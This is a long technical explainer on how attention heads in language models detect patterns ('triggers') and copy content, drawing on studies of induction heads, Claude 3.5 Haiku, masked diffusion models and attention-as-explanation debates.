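A high copying score doesn't by itself identify an induction head, because many other heads also copy. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were copying heads, although such a model has no induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) removed heads from OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, from least to most important for a set of tasks, and tracked how much of the model's total prefix matching and copying remained. Much of the prefix matching remained, but copying fell quickly and steadily, so even unimportant heads had some ability to copy.

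Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, conclude from the OPT study that prefix matching alone is the better test. They mistakenly describe that study as removing heads in order of copying score, but it supports their point either way. They scored heads in Llama-3.1-8B by prefix matching alone, then removed the highest-scoring ones while the model classified strings such as "XHXH" as patterned or not, with ten examples in the prompt. Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more cut recall by about 76% on patterned letter strings and by 53 to 63% on two tasks with patterned word pairs.

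Prefix matching therefore seems to find heads that matter. But Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after removing these heads, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model. Setting the heads' attention weights to zero also removed the match and the copy together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two the tasks needed.

Other researchers still require both scores. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond when a cue in the prompt names a particular answer. To check that these were not just induction heads, the study looked for heads in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none was an opinion head. The copying score helped to separate the two kinds of head, because the ten opinion heads showed essentially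 no copying on random sequences.

Prefix-matching and copying scores are only loosely related. The top 5% on each score contains about 51 heads. Seven heads are in both groups, more than the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated, but about 44 of the top heads for prefix matching are not in the top 5% for copying.

Some of these may be heads whose response isn't finished when they write it. The copying score converts a head's output straight into logits, as if no later layer existed. Olsson and colleagues give scores for three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model:

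| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies literal text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends from a word in one language to the word in an earlier translation that matches what should come next. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further. It matches prefixes better than the literal copier does, but a strict threshold on copying would still exclude it.

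*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) measures copying by a head's causal effect on what the model copies. Its scores for copying single tokens and whole concepts each correlate with the matching scores for the corresponding attention patterns, and a few heads in each model seem to do both. Researchers disagree largely because they are looking for different things. Prefix matching is enough to find heads that detect a repetition. The copying score adds evidence about what those heads do next, but a low score doesn't rule out a response that later layers complete.

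### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Random tokens show that a head can match a repetition, but they don't show which properties it uses in ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution, which splits a score into pairs of features, to this prompt:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown that information about "Sally" travels from its first occurrence to the final "Aunt", but it treated the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

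The heads that copy the name combine two heuristics. One part of their score is higher for any name, and another is higher specifically for the names of aunts and uncles. The second part depends on "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", which the model can compute there only because earlier heads bring information from the first "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues also found these earlier heads, which act as previous-token heads by connecting an "Aunt" feature at the first "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally".

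However, the earlier heads don't seem to attend to the previous token just because of its position. Most of their attention score came from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which responds to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." A head that appears to detect position on this prompt may instead be detecting titles. The researchers left positional information out of this analysis, though, and it would probably matter in a text that mentions several aunts.

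To test the match, they chose the 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most to carrying the name. In those heads they reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only on the key side of the QK circuit. The values stayed as they were, so any head that still attended to "Sally" could have copied it as before. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. (The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because others compensate.)

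Editing detection alone was therefore enough to remove the copied response. The model still predicted an aunt's name, so the response to the word "Aunt" itself remained. This is strong causal evidence for one prompt, but it doesn't show how often induction depends so heavily on a single kind of feature.

#### Two matches at once

A second prompt gives the aunt two names:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary

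Haiku completes it with "Sue", and this time two matches contribute separately to the score. A "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, which is the textbook induction match. "Name of aunt/uncle" features in the query also pair with similar features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

The weak cross terms mean that the head isn't using a single combined direction for both matches. Put the four contributions in a table, with query features as rows and key features as columns. If one direction did all the work, each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, and the table would have rank 1. The entries would then satisfy

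$$C_{11}\,C_{22} = C_{12}\,C_{21}$$

If the rank were 1 and both matches contributed 4, the cross terms would have to multiply to 16, for example if each were also 4. The cross terms were weak, so the rank must be at least 2. Kamath and colleagues also saw several other pairs, including a preference for names that doesn't depend on the query.

Separate matches add up in the score, but the softmax makes their combined effect on attention much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each match adds 4 and 100 other tokens score 0. A token with one match gets about 35% of the attention, while a token with two matches scores 8 and gets about 97%. A head can therefore respond strongly only when two properties occur together, even though its QK circuit checks each one independently. It could detect a two-part trigger in the same way, with a moderate response to either part alone.

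These results fit the view in the survey by Barez and colleagues that induction heads belong to wider circuits of features spread across many components. On this view, the two-head circuit is the simplest case, and its core mechanism still applies to large models. Earlier layers move information about the context, and later heads use that information to select what to copy.

### A match on sound

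The query and key don't have to match on a token or even a meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that behaves like an ordinary induction head on some text. At the "'m" in "I'm", for example, it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". But in a poem, it attended most strongly from the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after the rhyming word "dream".

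QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only this matching step was abstract. The OV circuit read a feature for "the current token is a line break" and wrote one that raises the logit of a line break, as a literal copying head would.

So the detector can become much more general while the response stays the same. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, pair "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Olsson and colleagues had earlier tested their pattern-matching head on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar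 problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colon went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories. The head often skipped lines that shared a word but had a different combination.

Some heads that make an abstract match, such as the translation head, don't then copy literally. The rhyme head's match was hard to find with standard measures. The induction score in *HeadVis* is the average attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, so it doesn't count rhymes. In Haiku, heads in early layers mostly matched literal tokens, while those in the middle layers made looser matches. A search that relies on this score will therefore tend to miss detectors in the middle layers, where heads would probably detect a trigger defined by meaning or style.

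### When the current token is hidden

In all these examples, the induction head can build its query from the current token. This often isn't possible in masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model that starts from a text with some or all tokens masked and fills in the gaps over several steps, using context on both sides. Every masked position has the same embedding, so the embedding doesn't indicate which earlier passage to look for.

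Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models with matching architectures of one to three attention layers. Suppose the text contains X B Y in one place and X, a mask and Y in another. In the masked models, one head in the first layer writes the token to the left of each position into the stream, and another writes the token to the right. After that layer, the streams at the mask and at B are roughly

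$$x_{\text{mask}} = e_{\text{mask}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}e_X + W_{OV}^{\text{next}}e_Y$$

$$x_B = e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}e_X + W_{OV}^{\text{next}}e_Y$$

An induction head in the second layer matches the parts that the two streams share. Both its query and its key depend on earlier heads, so the circuit uses both Q-composition and K-composition. Catruna and Radoi split the attention scores by component and found that the largest term in every induction head came from the same first-layer head on both the query and key sides. That term added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term added less than 2.4.

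One measure of induction is the log probability of the right token in a repeated random sequence minus its log probability in a sequence without the repetition. In two-layer masked models, the repetition raised the log probability by an average of 4.13 nats when the copy came earlier in the text and 4.07 when it came later. An increase of this size makes the right token about 60 times as likely. One-layer models of both kinds scored near zero, as the two-step mechanism predicts.

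The second neighbour explains the masked models' advantage. When the only visible nearby tokens were the four to the left of the mask, the two-layer masked models scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the left-to-right models. The masked models scored about 4.4 when the neighbours on both sides were visible. Masking more of the rest of the text had little effect. With 90% of the tokens masked, the score stayed high as long as the two nearest tokens on each side were visible, and it fell to about 0.5 when the nearby tokens were hidden.

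Catruna and Radoi also tested cases where the two neighbours supported different tokens. For a mask between X and Y, they supplied one passage in which B followed X and another in which C came before Y. The models gave B and C nearly equal probabilities, with B at most about 1.4 times as likely as C, compared with 8 to 16 times when both neighbours supported B. Removing the head that writes the left neighbour moved the prediction towards C, and removing the head that writes the right neighbour moved it towards B. Each neighbour can therefore trigger copying on its own, much as the two matches in "Aunt Mary Sue" contribute separately.

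In one closely examined induction head, copying worked in the familiar way, with attention to a token tending to raise that token's logit. But across the whole vocabulary, the copied token got the highest logit only about one time in five. Each of the six models analysed in detail had four or five main induction heads, so no single head needs to copy perfectly for the group to succeed.

In these small models, which had no MLP layers and were tested on random tokens, detection depended heavily on the two first-layer heads. Removing either one cut the induction score by 1.6 to 3.3 nats, from starting scores of 3.5 to 4.9, even though the weights of the later copying heads didn't change. It isn't known whether large diffusion models use the same circuit on natural text.

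## What else do attention heads look for in language models?

Induction heads match content that two positions share, but a QK circuit can score many other relations between two residual stream vectors. Some heads respond when two words agree, others when they conflict, and one in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the item that doesn't belong in a list. Researchers usually guess the relation from attention patterns or QK attribution, then change either the query or the key and check whether the attention changes.

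### Agreement and conflict

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the features behind both answers drew on the token "banana", but through different heads. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. The inputs from "banana" didn't themselves differ in any way that explained the two answers. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

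QK attribution showed that these heads compare colour features in the query with banana features in the key. Yellow and banana together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while red and banana do the reverse. Concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties of things, and discordance heads write one for discordant statements. The model's answer therefore depends mainly on which heads attend to "banana", and much less on the information they copy from that token.

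To test this, the researchers took the yellow prompt and changed only the query side of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate strengths. The values at "banana" did not change, so changing the match was enough to change the answer. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Flipping "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took larger changes than flipping "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and all have to agree, while a single clear conflict is enough for a "No".

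The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts 18+5=23 and rejects 18+6=23, and in both cases the heads attend from "23" to the second number being added. A query feature for numbers that are 5 apart raises the concordance heads' score for "5" and the discordance heads' score for "6". The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first.

The weights also distinguish the two kinds of head without any features. If both positions contain the same vector $v$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the score is

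$$s = \frac{v^\top W_{QK}\,v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{\lambda\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Positive eigenvalues therefore raise the attention score for shared content, and negative ones lower it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues skew positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. This result fits their account but doesn't show which properties the heads compare.

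Another group of heads in Haiku helps produce opposites. Given a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). These heads match "opposite" features in the query with "adjective" features in the key. When the researchers weakened the "opposite" features in the query, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

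### The odd one out

A head in Haiku's middle layers attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence they wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They guessed that the head attends to things that do *not* belong with the query.

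They tested the guess on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all of them were in a certain country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other. A head that ranked the cities at random would do this 20% of the time.

The geometry of the queries and keys explains how. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the mean from each set. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities is +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

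The head doesn't need a feature for "foreign" to do this. It only has to push down the scores of the cities that match, and the softmax then gives their share of the attention to the one that is left. Suppose the foreign city scores 0 and the other four score −3 each. Of the attention that goes to the five cities, the foreign one gets

$$\frac{1}{1+4e^{-3}} \approx 83\%$$

The behaviour was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia that mentioned Ivory Coast once, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" to a seemingly unrelated "a". The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a", which is another example of K-composition.

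Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, cut it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This is well above Zambia's figure but well below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" probably contributes. Many of the head's other strong examples don't clearly fit the pattern either, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of how the head handles places.

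### One response to many matches

To confirm that certain heads in Haiku look for correct answers, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the text of one option in a multiple-choice question and added them to the text of another. Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads, which they call the answer-selection head, on a broad sample of text. None of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question.

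In the examples they analysed, the OV circuit always copied content from the attended token, but the query and key features that matched varied. In a multiple-choice question, a query feature for being about to give the answer matched a key feature for the correct answer. In a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, the matching features were entirely different. In each case, earlier layers had marked some content as relevant, and the model was about to produce content with that mark. Like the rhyme-matching head, this head matches on an abstract property and produces a literal output.

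Whether this is one detector or many depends on how similar the features look to the head. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searched for other features with similar results. They found several other kinds of "relevant content" that were nearly orthogonal to it in the residual stream but close to it as keys. This is possible because the key matrix discards most dimensions. In the simplest case, two orthogonal features become the same one-dimensional key:

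$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = W_K\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

The head would give both features the same score for any query. Luger and colleagues' best guess is therefore that the answer-selection head has a single, very general behaviour. But they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

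### Several detectors in one head

A head in Haiku's early layers is a much clearer case of several unrelated detectors. Researchers first studied it because it helps the model track the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things:

- It joins the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
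- It joins the pieces of long words. For example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The same plots for the answer-selection head showed one continuous cloud. They treat such plots only as a hint, because clusters can differ in ways that don't affect the attention scores. A stronger test, which they haven't done, would be to split the head into three heads with one behaviour each and show that together they reproduce the original.

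One head can hold unrelated detectors without mixing up their results because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later layers can read the two separately. A single MLP neuron can't do this because it always writes along the same direction.

#### Separating the detectors

Two detectors in one head can also support the same answer. Lee and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and then asked which box held a particular object, such as the jam. A head could find the box by order (the jam was the second object, so the head attends to the second box) or by the object's identity.

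The researchers separated order from identity with contrastive covariance, which compares query-key products for matching and non-matching keys. For order, the matching key was the box in the same place in the list as the object the prompt asked about. For identity, they compared that object's box with the box of a different object, the one asked about in a second version of the prompt. Order took up two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, while identity usually took up nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' keys within either set of dimensions moved some of the attention, and swapping them within both moved most of it. In one example, the order part of the score gave some support to one wrong box and the identity part to another, errors that would be easy to miss in the final attention pattern.

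Singular value decomposition doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It splits any $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 of these terms, and as with pairs of features, a term is large only if both positions contribute. Cho, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, 2026) treat these directions as features and label them automatically. They argue that this is better than continuing to add to the list of named head types, partly because one head can have several functions.

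Cho and colleagues also measured how selectively information moves between words. They put two words next to each other, saved the model's state at the second word, and patched it into other prompts to see how much the output changed. In layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, nouns for people and other animate beings had a larger effect on "who" than on "which", and inanimate nouns did the reverse. But the measure combines everything the first word contributed, so it doesn't separate the query-key match from what the heads copied.

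Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the same decomposition to find what causes a particular act of attention. Their method, ACC++, works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions where it attends.
2. Split the stream at one of the positions into what each earlier component wrote.
3. Project each of these contributions onto each singular direction, which gives a list of candidate signals.
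4. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight and remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

Unlike QK attribution, ACC++ accounts for competition from other tokens, because it recomputes the whole softmax after every removal. It also needs only one run of the model. Its circuits were about 2 to 10 times smaller than those from an earlier version of the method, and most of the signals used a single direction.

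A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so it may still be far from complete.

Even so, the signals showed that a head can find the correct name in different ways depending on the order of the names, a difference that isn't visible in its attention pattern. GPT-2 completes "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly", and one head in a late layer attends to "Kelly" and copies the name. Four earlier heads write a feature at "Kelly" that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient is the first of the two names, this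 feature can't identify it, and the late head instead receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structures. At the query position, the combined signals for the two name orders had negative cosine similarity.

Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that in mGPT, a multilingual model, the same heads were involved in the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some of the signals were specific to one language. Knowing which heads are involved in a behaviour may therefore not be enough to know what triggers it.

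### One detector across several heads

All these methods start from a single head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead splits up the weights of an entire small model and lets each piece extend over all the heads in a layer. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six heads per layer. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

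$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each position as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a factor between $g_c$ and 1. It draws some factors at random, chooses others to disrupt the model's output as much as possible, and requires the output to stay nearly the same in both cases. A subcomponent with $g_c = 0$ must therefore be safe to remove, halve or keep, while one with $g_c = 1$ is always kept in full. Penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small.

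The damaging factors matter because a small explanation can look better than it is. After the text "The princess lost", the model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents on their own raised that probability to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the researchers restored some of the others in the most damaging combination they could find. In the same kind of test, a set of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443.

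The full decomposition found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. For the QK circuit of head $h$, leaving out rotary position encoding, it gives

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top}\,U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The directions $V$ that read from the stream are the same for every head, and only the number in the middle depends on $h$. One pair of subcomponents can therefore raise the score for the same content in several heads.

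#### The "it + copula verb" detector

Copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "becomes", link a subject to a description. One query subcomponent in the model's second layer activates on most of them, but removing it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". It rarely matters after "she" or "they". This is because a query subcomponent adds to the attention score only if a suitable key subcomponent is active at an earlier position. One key subcomponent activates on "it", and another activates most strongly on "there" but also on "here" and "it".

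This detector acts mainly in one head, less in a second, and hardly at all in the other four. It is also too broad. A copula verb late in a text often attends back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The weights therefore implement a rule closer to "a copula verb with 'it' somewhere before it" than to the grammatical construction. The researchers don't know whether a larger model, or a later layer, would do better.

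Attention to recent tokens is spread across more heads. It depends on one query subcomponent, which is important at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent, which is important at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which makes many of the heads attend to recent boundaries in the text. The heads therefore share detectors, and several heads have more than one.

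The heads' OV circuits seem to write mostly to different parts of the residual stream, so one shared match may lead to several separate outputs. Removing a single head would then eliminate only some of the match's effects.

Luger and colleagues suspect that language models have detectors that are hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together, but they know of no confirmed example in a real model. These results don't quite settle the question. In the 67-million-parameter model, a researcher could have noticed the attention to previous tokens, and probably the "it + copula" detector, by looking at one head. The decomposition also shows that the other heads use the same query and key directions.

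It is also an imperfect copy of the model. With only the subcomponents it marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did when it was 8 to 12% of the way through training. A longer search for damaging combinations breaks it completely. Some of its detectors could therefore be missing parts.

### When the label is wrong

Researchers often label a detector by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts show what the detector responds to, but they are a poor guide to what *prevents* a response. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to replace such labels with explicit rules that they extracted from the weights of GPT-2 small. They describe three types:

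| Rule | Example | What the weights do |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | a Canadian city, then later "speaks", promotes "English" | the query attends to a key whose value raises the output feature |
| Absence | "Montreal", then later "speaks", suppresses "English" | a distractor takes attention away, and its value lowers the output feature |
| Counting | a feature is stronger when "games" appears several times | attention spreads over several tokens, so their number matters |

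To find the rules, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output. For each output feature, they then searched for key features whose values raise it and for query features that attend to those keys. For example, "If" followed later by "then" explained one feature in the first layer almost entirely. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but the results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts with the highest activations from texts with no activation.

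One feature with an absence rule activates near the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature's activation. The effect can be large, for the same reason that a trigger can take most of the attention from a sink. The texts that activate the feature most strongly probably don't contain "twitter", and someone reading them has no reason to notice its absence.

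Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. Between 5 and 25% of texts with a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. Adding a distractor to the start of texts that had activated a feature lowered the activation, and each extra copy lowered it further. A head could therefore detect a trigger in one text but miss it in another with one added distracting word.

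A model can implement a counting rule using an attention sink. If each copy of a word scores as high as the sink, $k$ copies together get $k/(k+1)$ of the attention, ignoring other tokens. That is 50% for one copy, 67% for two and 75% for three. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output grows with the number of copies, and a later layer could respond only when that output passes a threshold.

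Rules extracted from weights also have limitations. Friedman and colleagues assume that the features that attract attention also raise the output. This assumption can fail, for example, when a head attends to the previous token because of its position but copies its meaning.

The year detector in Haiku shows that a head's label can differ only slightly from its true rule. Its attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the limit. The exceptions are 13 years out of 1,000, so a test on 20 randomly chosen years would have had about a 77% chance of missing all of them.

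## Can detecting a trigger be separated from producing its effect?

Several experiments above changed a head's queries or keys but not its values. Choosing a position and writing its content are separate operations within one head, but they are much less cleanly separated across a whole model.

### The case for separation

Elhage and colleagues argue for separation with a thought experiment. Run a model that has only attention layers on some text and save every attention pattern. Then run it again with the saved patterns instead of computing new ones. The queries and keys do nothing in the second run, and all that remains is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. Leaving out layer normalization, the logits are therefore a linear function of the tokens. For a single layer, ignoring position, they are

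$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\,t_j\big)$$

where $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone. In the other terms, head $h$'s QK circuit sets the weight $A^h_{ij}$, and its OV circuit sets the logit changes in brackets, which depend only on the token at $j$.

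A researcher can therefore write out each circuit as its own table, with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. The same factoring is useful in deeper models. When Kamath and colleagues trace how one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku affects another at a later position, each head's contribution is the product of its attention weight, a number from its OV circuit, and the strengths of the two features. If the attention weight or the OV number is zero, the head contributes nothing.

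Lee and colleagues designed a task that completely separates detecting a trigger from producing its effect. Each of 16 items has some random matching features and, independently, one of ten labels. The query contains the matching features of one item but no label, and a single head has to find that item and output its label. In most settings the trained heads were 99% accurate. Swapping two items' keys within the matching dimensions moved all of the attention from one item to the other. In natural text, however, the properties that identify a token are often the ones that a head copies.

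### One head, two phrases

The separation has a cost, which the "keep … in mind" example from one-layer models has already shown. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram. It consists of an attended token $a$, the current token $b$ and a predicted token $c$, and a single head's effect on it has the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ is the logit change. No factor depends on both the current and the predicted token. Suppose a head gives "keep" 60% of its attention from "in" and 40% from "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 5 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay":

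| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 | +3 | +3 (unwanted) |
| "at" | 0.4 | +2 (unwanted) | +2 |

Changing the attention rescales a whole row, and changing the OV circuit rescales a whole column, so neither change can lower the unwanted entries without also lowering a wanted one.

The error may matter little in practice. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 20, so if "bay" would otherwise follow "in" once in 100,000 cases, it now follows about once in 5,000. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models and think they are probably a good trade for the model overall.

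A larger model can avoid the error in two ways. It can use two heads, one that attends from "in" and raises only "mind" and another that attends from "at" and raises only "bay". Each detector then has its own response. Or the head can copy information about "keep" to the current position and leave the rest to an MLP layer. Let $k$ be 1 if the head has copied "keep" and $n$ be 1 if the current token is "in". A neuron that computes

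$$\max(0,\;k+n-1)$$

is active only when both are 1, and its output weights can raise "mind" alone. Like the "Nobel Peace" neuron described earlier, this one belongs to both stages.

Some evidence suggests that real models match particular detectors with particular responses. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks of 100,000 simple features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, so training can jointly determine what information the feature moves and where. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which ignores how information moves, were harder to interpret and, except at the sparsest settings, either about as accurate or much less accurate. When each feature had to use a single head, the network needed roughly two to four times as many active features to reach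 the same error.

Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the QK and OV circuits are likely coupled and that researchers should study them together, although they present the results as preliminary. This is consistent with the frozen-pattern argument, because the two operations can be mathematically separate even if training usually fits them to each other.

### High attention, little effect

An attention pattern doesn't show how much a head writes, because the head's output is a sum of terms $\alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the attended position's vector transformed by the value and output matrices. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each term, $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, instead of $\alpha$ alone. They did this for BERT, an early Google transformer that reads text in both directions,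 on 992 sequences from Wikipedia.

BERT's separator token got a lot of attention but contributed little. For this token, the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ was −0.69, so the vector tended to be smaller when heads attended to the token more. For ordinary words, it was −0.06. The separator acts much like the attention sinks described earlier.

Among ordinary words, too, rarer words had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention was only 0.06. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so rarer words also tended to get somewhat more attention.

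The value path can help detect the trigger. Suppose a head attends equally to 100 tokens, and its value and output matrices turn the trigger into a vector of length 50 and every other token into almost zero. The head then writes a vector of length 0.5 when the trigger is present and almost zero otherwise, even though its attention pattern is the same in both cases. Friedman and colleagues describe a more realistic possibility, an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head finds the previous token by position, and only the value path distinguishes adjectives from other words.

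Length isn't the same as effect, though. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and later layers may ignore a long vector altogether.

#### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had already debated this question for older models, most of them recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the attention weights and left the rest of each trained model fixed. In one negative film review, the model's weights highlighted "waste". Very different weights, which highlighted "was", gave the same output of 0.01, and random permutations of the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

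The head equation suggests a reason. If every position has the same value vector $v$, then

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v = v$$

whatever the pattern is. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position before the attention layer, which probably makes the values similar. Jain and Wallace also tested models that process each word separately. On text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.65 to 0.81 in these models, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 in the recurrent ones.

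Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the parameters that compute a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so a researcher can't swap in arbitrary weights and treat them as equally valid. They also tested whether the tasks needed attention. Forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task that involved predicting diabetes from hospital records.

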